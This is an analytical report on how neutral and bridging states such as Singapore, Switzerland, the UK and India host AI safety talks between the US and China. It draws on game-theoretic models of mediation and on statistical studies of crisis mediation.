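# Neutral and Bridging States as Hosts of AI Talks Between Rival Powers

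## Who hosts AI talks between rival powers, and what a host provides

In May 2026 a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), held a two-day meeting in Singapore on which problems in AI safety research most need work. This research studies how to make AI systems reliable and secure and keep them under human control. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The meeting revised the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July. Its listed contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. These companies compete, and the US and Chinese governments both regard the lead in advanced AI as a matter of national security.

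Other states and some private bodies also host such meetings. The United Kingdom brought the American and Chinese governments to a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024. India held a world summit on AI in New Delhi in February 2026. Private organisers have run a series of meetings for scientists since 2023.

Rivals have a reason to attend because they can share some safety work without giving up much. Bengio and colleagues call such work an "area of mutual interest" and compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information. Their examples for AI, which exclude sensitive intellectual property, include risk thresholds, methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and ways to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments.

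### Two AI blocs, neither of them closed

An AI bloc is a group of states tied to one leading AI power by chips, investment, security or shared rules. The clearest example of the American bloc is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, semiconductors and computing infrastructure. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. China has its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories, and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*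 (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African states.

Kazakhstan belongs to both. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026), published three weeks before the signing in Shanghai, already listed it as a member of Pax Silica.

The two countries also still trade, though less freely than before. Chinese firms may still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, but they have ordered few. He described the American aim as to "de-risk" rather than decouple, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. In software, Washington ordered federal civilian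 agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their systems, while Microsoft had already put a DeepSeek model on sale to its own cloud customers, as *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in China's People's Daily, pointed out.

Most states that host AI talks partly belong to the American bloc. Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica declaration at the start, and India joined in February 2026, as Roy (2026) reported in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. The National's list of signatories does not include Switzerland. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), explicitly described the declaration as non-binding.

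### Conveners, mediators and bridging states

A convener provides a meeting's venue, guest list, agenda and secretariat, but doesn't have to propose terms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is one example. Four of the seven people in the secretariat of the 2026 Singapore exchange came from IMDA. Two came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

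A mediator goes further and carries information or proposals between rivals, or presses them to settle. Switzerland did this in Mozambique, where the government and the opposition asked for its help in 2016 and signed a peace agreement in August 2019. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026) uses "good offices" as the general term for a third party's help in settling a conflict. The term covers hosting, facilitation and mediation. In facilitation, Swiss diplomats bring the parties to the table but stay out of the discussion. In mediation, they also work on the content of a settlement. Hosts of AI talks have mostly kept to the less involved forms of help.

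Three further terms describe a state's position between the blocs:

- A neutral state stays out of military alliances and wars by law or declared policy. Switzerland is the standard case, although the Swiss disagree about what neutrality demands. After their government joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia, a campaign group proposed to write perpetual, armed neutrality into the constitution, Swissinfo reported.
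- A non-aligned state refuses standing membership of either bloc but may take sides on single issues, as India did over semiconductors.
- A bridging state is any state, neutral or not, that both sides accept as a host or go-between. Britain is a military ally of the United States, and it was still a bridging state in November 2023, when China came to Bletchley Park and signed the declaration there.

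A state can adopt neutrality on its own, but it can act as a bridge between rival powers only while both governments consent. It can therefore lose that role without changing any of its own laws or treaties.

### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, governments speak to governments, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva in 2024. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs such meetings, cites a China–US dialogue on nuclear strategy that two American research institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. It included serving officials and officers, retired officials and think-tank experts. Track 2 has no officials. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a private series in which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*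 described the group's September 2024 statement as the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West.

People can talk more freely in less official meetings, but they can promise less. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explains that officials at a Track 1.5 meeting attend in a personal capacity, which lets them go beyond their government's talking points and try out ideas that they can later disown. If official talks break down, the informal channel may survive. USIP staff also caution that Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks work best with some link to formal policy, through briefings, memos or participants who later advise their governments. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization moved from Track 2 to Track 1.

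The Singapore exchange is the closest to Track 1.5. Its contributors include people from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety or security institutes, the European Union's AI Office, an Indian ministry and a Chinese state research academy, but the list includes no US federal agency.

### What a host supplies

A host can provide a venue that both sides can accept without making a concession, issue an invitation that neither had to request, admit both delegations, control the agenda, and supply a text that isn't attributed to any government.

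Meeting in a rival's capital gives that rival the home ground, and the visiting delegation may have to justify the trip back home. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev avoided this by meeting in Geneva in 1985, as did Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin in 2021. Almost every state keeps a diplomatic mission in Geneva, so visiting delegations have colleagues there. Neutral ground is probably most useful when relations are at their worst, because rivals on tolerable terms can take turns hosting. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did so in 2026, meeting in the United States in September and in Shenzhen in November.

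A state that asks for talks can look weak, or seem to admit that its own AI programme is in trouble. A host that invites everyone at once removes this problem, since each side only has to accept. Traditional good offices offer less protection from these impressions. Switzerland offers them or waits for a request, and proceeds only if all parties to the conflict agree (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Good offices*, 2021). A regular conference or summit doesn't need this prior agreement, which may be why so much AI diplomacy since 2023 has taken that form.

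A host can make it easier for delegates to enter the country. *Swiss Peace Mediation*, a 2025 brochure from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, lists efficient visa procedures among the services that make Geneva useful to mediators. But a host cannot make another government let its scientists leave.

Setting the agenda is the closest a host comes to holding power. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that a convener influences which topics come up, how participants see the options, and "whose concerns structure the debate". The Singapore exchange covered technical research and excluded AI policy research, so participants avoided the questions on which their governments disagree most. Singapore did not control the agenda alone, since five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions.

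The same committee and all the participants commented on several rounds of drafts, and the text is presented as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". No government signed it, so none has to defend it, but it also binds nobody. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the steering committee, told Euronews (2025) after the first exchange that the Paris AI summit had left a false impression of disagreement about AI safety, and that Singapore's government had been clever to show otherwise. Turobov thinks a non-binding text can still matter, and cites the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. They were non-binding in 2019, but by 2024 they had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cited. That is one success, and it doesn't show how many other declarations had no effect.

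Hosts want something in return. Swiss rules allow good offices only where they serve Swiss interests as well as peace. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Singapore's minister for digital development, Teo (2026), called hosting a privilege and presented safety as part of Singapore's appeal as an AI hub that cannot outspend larger countries. Teo also worried about dependence on the few companies and countries that hold the most advanced AI. A state with that worry has reason to hedge by keeping working ties with both rivals, and hosting is a way to do so with fairly few resources.

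### The main meetings, 2023 to 2027

| Date | Place | Host | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2023 | Ditchley Park (England), later Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | Private organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and other private experts |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Governments, companies, researchers |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Switzerland, as venue | American and Chinese officials |
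| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Governments and companies |
| February 2025 | Paris | France | Governments, companies, civil society |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore | IMDA | Scientists, company staff, officials |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | Governments, companies, civil society |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Singapore | IMDA | Scientists, company staff, officials |
| September 2026 | United States | No third party | American and Chinese officials; both presidents |
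| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | No third party | Both presidents |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | Governments, international organisations, companies, academics, civil society |

The 2027 Geneva summit will be the fifth in the series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the summit's scientific and international profile.

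### Two questions for the evidence

Does a host influence what rivals agree to, or only provide a place to negotiate? Does it keep that role when Washington or Beijing presses it to choose a side?

Nobody can observe what rivals would have agreed to without a host, so a host's effect on agreement can't be measured directly. One partial substitute is to compare what each country already says at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. Because the study excluded international declarations, the overlap is in what each country tells its own public and industry. A joint text that only repeats this overlap is weak evidence that the host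 achieved anything.

By comparison, no third state hosted the direct talks between China and the United States in autumn 2026. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they then agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, by Bessent's account, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Earlier meetings in third countries may have helped prepare for these talks, but the order of events alone cannot prove that they did.

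Formal models can show under what assumptions a third party changes a bargain, for instance by passing on information that rivals would not believe from each other, but they do not show whether those assumptions hold for AI. Statistical studies of mediation draw on many real conflicts. Their main weakness is the selection effect, which arises because mediators are not assigned to disputes at random. Mediators will look less useful than they are if they take on the hardest disputes, and more useful if they prefer disputes already close to settlement.

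Cold War arms talks are useful for comparison because they are over and their results are known. But there were few of them, and hosts are not the best judges of how much their hosting mattered. The Swiss foreign ministry, for example, says its hosting of East–West conferences helped end the Cold War, which is a strong claim to make about providing a venue.

The most direct evidence on durability comes from the records of Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and India, which show who still came after a host had moved closer to one side. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and staff of four large Chinese companies contributed to its document the following year. Participants can add what no public record holds, such as why a delegation changed its position, but people who have spent years on a dialogue have reasons to think well of it. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher,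 Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews the evidence on unofficial dialogue and suggests which form might help in which circumstances, without trying to judge whether dialogue works.

The agreed texts show which subjects rivals will put in writing and which they avoid. Data on visas and exit limits are relevant to both who hosts and what a host provides, because a state loses its role as host if its guests cannot travel, whatever its diplomats do.

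## Formal models: when a third party changes what rivals can agree

A formal model of bargaining reduces a dispute to a few choices, puts a number on each outcome for each side, and works out what each would do if it expected the other to choose well too. Most such models start from the question of why rivals often fail to settle, even though conflict harms both sides and there is usually a settlement both would prefer. The usual explanation is private information. Each side knows better than its rival how much it is prepared to suffer, and each gains by exaggerating. A third party might help by making some of that information believable. The models reach different conclusions about which third parties can do so, largely because they make different assumptions about what the rivals don't know.

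### Why rivals ignore a mediator that wants only peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, concludes that a government believes a call for restraint only from a mediator that is on its side. The paper compares two attempts to persuade a government to give way. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig later admitted that his sympathy was with the British. In the second case, the mediator was Russia, which was known to lean towards Serbia. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals.

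In the underlying model, two sides divide something of value. Side 1 is content with the present division. Side 2 may prefer to fight over it, depending on the cost of fighting, which Side 1 doesn't know. A mediator has evidence about that cost, which is right more often than not. The mediator tells Side 1 either that Side 2 is likely to fight or that it is likely to back down. Side 1 then makes one offer, and Side 2 accepts it or fights. Economists call the mediator's message cheap talk because the mediator loses nothing by sending it and it commits nobody.

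If Side 1 believes that Side 2 will fight, it offers more, and a larger offer makes conflict less likely. A mediator that cares only about avoiding conflict will therefore report that Side 2 is ready to fight, whatever evidence it has. Side 1 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the report and acts on what it believed before.

A made-up example, simpler than Kydd's model, illustrates this with numbers. Side A can concede to a demand from Side B or hold out. If A concedes, it gets 0.5. If it holds out, it gets 1 when B yields and 0 when B fights. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is resolved, meaning it will fight. Holding out is then worth 0.6 on average, so A holds out, and conflict follows 40% of the time. Now suppose there is a mediator whose evidence about B is right 90% of the time, and that A believes the mediator's reports.

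| What the mediator's evidence indicates | How often | Chance that B is resolved | Value to A of holding out | Value to A of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 58% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| B is resolved | 42% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The difficulty arises in the first row, where the evidence indicates that B is weak and the chance that B is resolved is only 0.04/0.58, or about 7%. A would do well to hold out. But a mediator that wants only peace sees a 7% risk of conflict if it tells the truth and none if it lies, so it reports that B is resolved. A expects this and ignores the report, so the risk of conflict stays at 40%.

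Suppose instead that the mediator also cares about A's payoff, with a weight b, and counts a conflict as a loss of 1. Telling the truth is then worth 0.93b − 0.07 to the mediator and lying is worth 0.5b, so it tells the truth if b is at least 0.16. It has no reason to lie in the second row, because there A's interest and peace both favour a concession. A can therefore believe both messages. A holds out only when told that B is weak, and conflict happens only when that report is wrong, which is 4% of the time. A's average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

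The mediator that wanted only peace would also have preferred a 4% risk of conflict to a 40% risk, but it cannot achieve this because lying looks safer in each individual case. The more it dislikes conflict, the more weight it must put on A's payoff before it tells the truth. If it counts conflict as a loss of 2, that weight is 0.32. Poor evidence has an even larger effect. If the evidence is right 70% of the time, the weight must be 0.8, and honest reports reduce the risk of conflict only to 12%.

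Kydd's full model also sets an upper limit on bias. A mediator that cares too much about the stake, compared with the cost of fighting, would hide real danger from its own side to stop it conceding. Kydd's illustrative values include evidence that is right only 60% of the time. Putting those values into the model's formulas shows that the mediator must be close to fully partisan, valuing the stake between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as Side 1 does.

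With the same values, an honest mediator doesn't reduce the overall chance of conflict, although Kydd writes that mediation makes conflict less likely. The chance is 12.5% without a mediator. With one, it is 5% after a warning and 20% after a report that Side 2 will probably back down. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is still 12.5%. Side 1 can choose any offer in this model, and it uses good news to bargain harder. A third party that is honest, informed and believed can therefore help one side's bargaining more than it helps peace. The simple example is too optimistic because A could only hold out or concede, so better information led directly to peace.

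The two historical cases are weaker evidence than the model's logic. Kydd cites a competing account of 1999, in which Russia's preferences no longer matched Milosevic's and the threat of invasion was unimportant. If that account is right, Chernomyrdin succeeded for some reason other than the one the model gives.

### Mediators' own interests

Before these models, Zartman and Touval (1985) argued that power politics shapes mediation, and that the mediator's motives need study along with those of the parties. In later work, which Kydd quotes, they wrote that "leverage is the ticket to mediation". By leverage they meant the ability to extract concessions, through rewards, threats or a change in what a side can expect if it refuses. Henry Kissinger's diplomacy after the 1973 Arab–Israeli war fits this view. According to Kydd, if Kissinger wanted Egypt to recover the Sinai, it was because this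 could win the United States an ally and weaken Soviet influence in the region, not because Washington cared much about who owned the desert itself.

Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, adds that bias helps if the mediator delivers the agreement of the side it favours. The parties still expect the mediator to be trustworthy and to carry messages reliably. Kydd's model gives one explanation of how a mediator could secure that agreement without threats: the favoured side believes its warning and concedes. Oddly, this implies that the favoured side should give up more than usual when a biased mediator succeeds.

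If Singapore, the United Kingdom and India signed the Pax Silica declaration because they share American preferences, the model implies that Washington would be more inclined to believe them as hosts about what China will not accept, and Beijing would be less inclined to believe them about what the United States will not accept. But signing a non-binding declaration on supply chains is weak evidence of what a government wants on AI safety.

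A mediator of this kind must also know something about the side it does not favour, and Kydd thinks this makes good mediators rare. Haig could judge British resolve because he had worked with British officials for years, but that work had also made him sympathetic to them. A state that leans towards China but knows Washington's thinking well would be useful in Beijing, and few states fit that description. Kydd mentions one possible solution but does not model it. When there are several issues, a mediator may side with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. A non-aligned state such as India could in principle do this.

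### Trust requires a different mediator

Rivals can also fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat. Kydd (2005) models this problem in *The Honest Broker*, a working version of a paper published in 2006, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bias.

Two sides each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses and the other gains by cheating. A trustworthy side gains no more from cheating than from mutual cooperation, so it will cooperate if it expects the other to. An untrustworthy side gains more from cheating, so it always cheats. The mediator has some evidence about both sides, perhaps from how they behaved on an earlier issue, and privately tells each whether the other looks trustworthy.

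How much reassurance a side needs depends on the stakes. A trustworthy side that would gain 0.5 by cheating and lose 1 if cheated cooperates only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Below that it stays out, even though it would rather cooperate, and a trustworthy rival might do the same. A credible assurance from a mediator could raise both sides' estimates enough for them to cooperate.

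A mediator that wants only cooperation cannot credibly vouch for either side, because it would vouch for anybody. If the mediator favours Side 1, Side 1 can trust its warnings about Side 2, because the mediator doesn't want Side 1 exploited, but Side 2 can't trust what it says about Side 1, because the mediator would be glad to see Side 2 take the risk of cooperating whether or not Side 1 is trustworthy. To be honest with both, a mediator must prefer no deal to one in which either side exploits the other, a preference Kydd calls exploitation aversion. In a territorial dispute, this requires a mediator that wants a compromise for its own sake and does not fear renewed conflict so much that it would say anything to prevent it.

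The two models can both be right. In Kydd's earlier model, the mediator either shares one side's preferences or doesn't care how the parties divide the stake. The model does not consider a mediator that prefers a division in the middle. Such a mediator is in a sense biased towards both sides, because each can rely on it not to want that side exploited. The two papers also concern different advice. A warning to concede because the rival will fight is most believable from a friend, while advice to take a risk because the rival will keep its word is most believable from someone who would mind if either side were cheated.

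The requirement is less strict when mediation is repeated. A moderately biased mediator may stay honest to keep its role if the parties would dismiss it for vouching for a side that then cheats. Kydd compares this with the private judges at medieval fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing and had a long-term interest in being reliable. Scandinavian countries that specialise in conflict resolution may have a similar incentive. A politician near the end of a term has less incentive to stay honest. Kydd's example is Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain a great deal from one success and little from future mediation.

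So the same bias that makes a third party's warning believable can make its reassurance hard to believe. Much of what rivals would want from each other on AI is reassurance, for example that a competitor will also hold back a dangerous system. On this model, Pax Silica membership should somewhat reduce a host's credibility, but the effect should be smaller if the host holds meetings year after year and would lose that role by misleading either side.

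### Mediators with no information of their own

In both of Kydd's models, the mediator starts with evidence the parties lack. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask where that evidence comes from. If the mediator gets it by asking the parties, they have the same reasons to lie to the mediator as to each other.

In their example, Country 1 makes a single demand of Country 2. War would cost Country 1 0.1 and would cost Country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only Country 2 knows which. Let p be Country 1's chance of winning. Country 2 would accept a demand of p + 0.1 in either case, but would accept p + 0.5 only if its cost is 0.5. If Country 2 refuses, Country 1 gets its war payoff of p − 0.1. The higher demand is therefore worth p + 0.2 on average, which is more than the lower one, so Country 1 makes it and war follows half the time.

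A mediator now asks Country 2 about its costs. If Country 1 will believe the report, a high-cost Country 2 will claim to have low costs, because Country 1 will then lower its demand by 0.4. If Country 1 won't believe the report, Country 2 can safely tell the truth, but Country 1 can't use the information. Mediation runs into one of these problems whether the mediator favours one side, wants peace or has no preference.

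Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds well beyond the example, for any number of rounds of talks, public or private, as long as each side can refuse a settlement that is worse for it than war. In their setting, the rivals are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting, and a mediator without outside information can produce exactly the same outcomes as direct talks could. Part of the proof shows how two rivals could replace their mediator. Each announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which gives a fair lottery that neither side can rig alone. The result determines which of the mediator's possible recommendations they follow. If either side departs from it, both reject the settlement, so neither gains by departing.

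Under the theorem, a mediator may still help if it has information of its own. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, an American official who went to India and Pakistan during their crisis in 1990. He brought findings from US intelligence and war games, which indicated that war would benefit neither country. Neither government could have learned this from the other. But a third party can more easily find out how a war would go than how much a leader would sacrifice to avoid one.

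### What a mediator gains by keeping a secret

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani do find a use for a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it. In their model, each side is either strong or weak, which affects who would win a war and therefore what its rival could expect from fighting. The result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because in their model a rival's secret is its own cost of war, which doesn't affect the other side's war payoff.

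The mediator meets each side in private, asks whether that side is strong, and then recommends a division or gives up. A strong side that knows its rival is weak will insist on the larger share. So the mediator sometimes recommends equal shares both when one side is strong and the other weak and when both are strong. A strong side that receives this recommendation can't tell which kind of rival it has, and fighting another strong side would be damaging, so it accepts. A weak side has less to fear from admitting its weakness, because its rival may never find out.

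The paper's formulas give the chance of peace with and without a mediator. Suppose each side has an even chance of being strong, war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and a strong side fighting a weak one expects to end up with 0.65 of the original value. With no exchange of information, the highest achievable chance of peace is 50%. Direct talks, in which both sides state their strength once and simultaneously, raise this to about 79%, and the best mediator raises it to about 83%. At these values, direct talks provide most of the gain, and the mediator's discretion adds less than five percentage points.

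Even this gain needs a mediator that sometimes walks away. Without the risk of breakdown, weak sides would always claim to be strong. When both sides claim to be strong in the example, the mediator gives up two times out of three. Direct talks have to fail six times out of seven in that case, because they cannot hide weakness and so must punish bluffing harder. Kydd objected to earlier models with this feature in 2003, arguing that a real mediator that wants to prevent conflict will not let talks collapse when it has the information to save them. Hörner and colleagues accept that their result depends on the mediator's commitment to walk away, and write that without it mediation may do no better than direct talks. They also have not proved that mediation would beat longer and more elaborate forms of direct talk.

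### When rivals are ready to talk

The models assume that the two sides are already bargaining. Zartman's *Ripeness* (2000) contrasts an approach to negotiation that focuses on the substance of a settlement with one that focuses on its timing. A dispute is ripe when both sides believe that they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate": neither can win by escalating, and the deadlock is painful to both. They must also see a possible way out. According to a summary of Zartman's work by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, such moments tend to come with a catastrophe that is approaching, has happened or has only just been avoided. In an essay that Burgess and Burgess quote, Zartman stresses that ripeness depends on how the parties themselves perceive their position.

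This is also the theory's weak point, because outsiders can rarely observe perceptions directly and may infer that a dispute was ripe from the fact that talks succeeded. Ripeness then explains every success after the event without helping to predict any. The concept is more useful as a warning to mediators that a good proposal can fail because it comes too early.

The rivalry over AI does not look like a hurting stalemate, because each government can still hope to get or keep a lead and the race brings economic gains as well as costs. On Zartman's account, a host should therefore not expect the two to stop racing. A serious AI accident could quickly change their view, and a host with an established meeting would then be useful. Ripeness matters less for technical meetings on areas of mutual interest than it would for a treaty, because such meetings require much less of the rivals.

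### What carries over to a meeting of scientists

Most conveners of AI talks don't act as Kydd's mediators do. Singapore did not privately tell Beijing how far Washington would go, or advise either government to concede. A convener of scientists often has no secret information to pass on. It asks nobody to take its word about a rival's resolve, so the finding that a neutral party lacks credibility matters little to it. But it also cannot claim credit for a drop like the one from 40% to 4% in the worked example, because that drop came entirely from the mediator's evidence.

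Fey and Ramsay's result applies more directly. Only a government knows how much economic growth it would give up to make AI safer, and it has reason to misstate the amount whether it speaks to its rival or through a host. If the two governments can already talk to each other, a host that relays their statements adds nothing on this question. To help with such questions, a host would need information of its own. A state with a laboratory able to test both sides' models, for example, would be in something like Gates's position.

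Much of what scientists discuss is different because listeners can check it. If a Chinese laboratory presents a method for detecting dangerous capabilities, an American one can test it without having to trust the presenter. Models of cheap talk do not cover claims that a listener can check, and they give no reason to think such exchanges are useless. They do suggest why these exchanges should go more smoothly than talks about intentions. In this respect, the choice of technical topics at the Singapore exchange suits a host with no secrets and no leverage.

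The advantage that Hörner and colleagues find for mediators could in principle apply to AI talks. The capability of a rival's unreleased systems is information about its strength, and affects what both sides can expect from an unrestrained race. But the host would have to question each side separately, keep the answers confidential, and be willing to end the talks. The Singapore exchange circulated drafts to all its participants for comment and published the result. This process is closer to the model's open conference, which Hörner and colleagues count as direct talks. A host could add private consultations, but would find it harder to threaten to cancel a summit that it wants for its own prestige.

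Kydd's work on trust applies partly to conveners. An invitation implies that the guests are worth talking to, but the convener does not formally vouch for them. The point about repetition fits better, since a host that hopes to hold the next meeting risks losing it by slanting the agenda or the final text.

### A place to meet, and no need to ask first

A third party can also help rivals coordinate, which requires neither secret information nor leverage. If both sides want to meet and only have to settle where and when, each gains by going where the other goes. Kydd notes that cheap talk usually works well in such cases, because neither side benefits from misleading the other about the meeting place. A host's announcement of a date and city is believable for the same reason. The host doesn't have to be neutral for this to work, but both sides must be willing to go there.

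A host can also help when proposing talks would make a government appear weak. Suppose that talks are worth 0.3 to each government, but the one that proposes them loses 0.4 by appearing weak. Neither proposes them. If a host invites both and each loses only 0.1 by accepting, each gains 0.2 overall by coming. The host makes the talks possible without changing either government's preferences or passing on information. It can reduce the risk further by sounding out both governments quietly and announcing the meeting only if both agree, so that neither suffers a public refusal.

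Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares mediation with direct talks that are already possible. They point out that some governments, such as those of the United States and Iran, have no embassies in each other's countries, and that domestic politics can make direct talks difficult for others. Israel's government, for example, faced strong opposition to negotiating with the Palestinians when Norway provided cover for the secret talks that led to the Oslo Accords.

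A government that expects to lose more by accepting a host's invitation than it would gain from the talks won't attend. Rivals also need a host much less once they can approach each other without embarrassment. The American and Chinese governments held their AI talks in autumn 2026 without a third state, which suggests that the risk of asking was no longer the obstacle by then. Scientists and companies may still need a host when their governments do not, because they can't summon one another to an official meeting.

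Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed a data set of 688 crises, mostly after 1945. Disputes were more likely to end when third parties helped the two sides communicate, a category that includes providing a meeting place. They found no significant effect for go-betweens that entered before any third party had done its own fact-finding. Their theory predicts this pattern, but their estimate for the go-betweens is imprecise and does not rule out a benefit. The selection effect may also make meeting places look more helpful than they are, if third parties offer a room mainly to rivals who already want to talk.

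## Statistical studies: which mediators obtain agreements

Statistical studies of mediation treat each international crisis, or each phase of a war, as one case. Researchers record whether a third party mediated, what it did and how the case ended, then look for patterns. Much of this work uses the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data on crises since 1918. In *Politics by Means Other than War*, Beardsley (2006) analysed 436 of these crises, along with 1,266 phases from SHERFACS, a second data set that splits conflicts into phases. Third parties mediated in 126 of the crises and 196 of the phases, so most cases had no mediator.

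### Hosting, proposing and pressing

The ICB researchers sort mediators by style. A facilitating mediator helps the parties communicate and makes sure they have the same information. A formulating mediator also proposes terms, and a manipulating mediator uses rewards and threats to change what the parties will accept. Both data sets count good offices as facilitation, so that category is closest to what hosts of AI talks do.

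Manipulation is the mediation style most effective at producing formal agreements. Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found in *Mediating International Crises* that mediated crises ended in compromise and agreement more often than unmediated ones, and that manipulators got better results than facilitators. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) separated three outcomes in the crises of 1918 to 2001: a formal agreement, a contribution to ending the crisis, and lower tension afterwards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on the first two and facilitation on the third. The finding on facilitation is more encouraging for a state like Singapore or Switzerland, which has little to threaten Washington or Beijing with.

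Wilkenfeld and colleagues also ran experiments with human subjects, which are valuable because the researchers, rather than the disputants, can decide who gets a mediator. Mediation again led to more agreements, and it made the simulated crises shorter and left participants more satisfied. In a later experiment by the same group, which Beardsley describes, however, participants with a mediator reached less beneficial outcomes as the range of settlements acceptable to both sides widened. Having more options may have confused them, or encouraged each side to hold out for its favourite. Beardsley doubts that this carries over to governments, which face real losses and whose possible outcomes are far less clearly defined.

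*Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner, 2022), a review of the field partly funded by the Swiss foreign ministry, cites Böhmelt's 2010 comparison of official and unofficial diplomacy. Official mediators were the most effective, which Böhmelt attributed to their greater leverage, but official and unofficial efforts together looked more promising than either alone. The review also quotes a 2009 study by Heldt, which recommends a few quick attempts at mediation followed by direct talks with a moderator. Heldt estimated that switching to direct talks raised the likelihood of a negotiated end by 700%, to eight times its previous level.

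An effect that large should arouse suspicion. As Rohner points out about a similar finding on face-to-face meetings, rivals who agree to meet have often already begun to get on better, in which case the meeting gets credit for an improvement that came before it.

### How easy disputes flatter a host

This is the selection effect, and a made-up example shows how much it can distort the results. Suppose neutral hosts and powerful mediators each handle 100 disputes. The powerful mediators obtain agreements more often in both easy and hard disputes, but most of the easy ones go to the neutral hosts.

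| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral hosts | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Powerful mediators | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The neutral hosts' overall settlement rate is 20 percentage points higher than the powerful mediators', but it is 10 points lower for both easy and hard disputes. If each group had handled as many easy disputes as hard ones, the neutral hosts would have settled 45% and the powerful mediators 55%.

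Beardsley found something like this pattern in the ICB and SHERFACS data. Mediators with few resources tended to get the crises that were easiest to resolve. Great powers and biased mediators got harder ones, and the hardest often had no mediator. Beardsley argues that parties turn to a powerful mediator only when they need one, because it can also coerce them.

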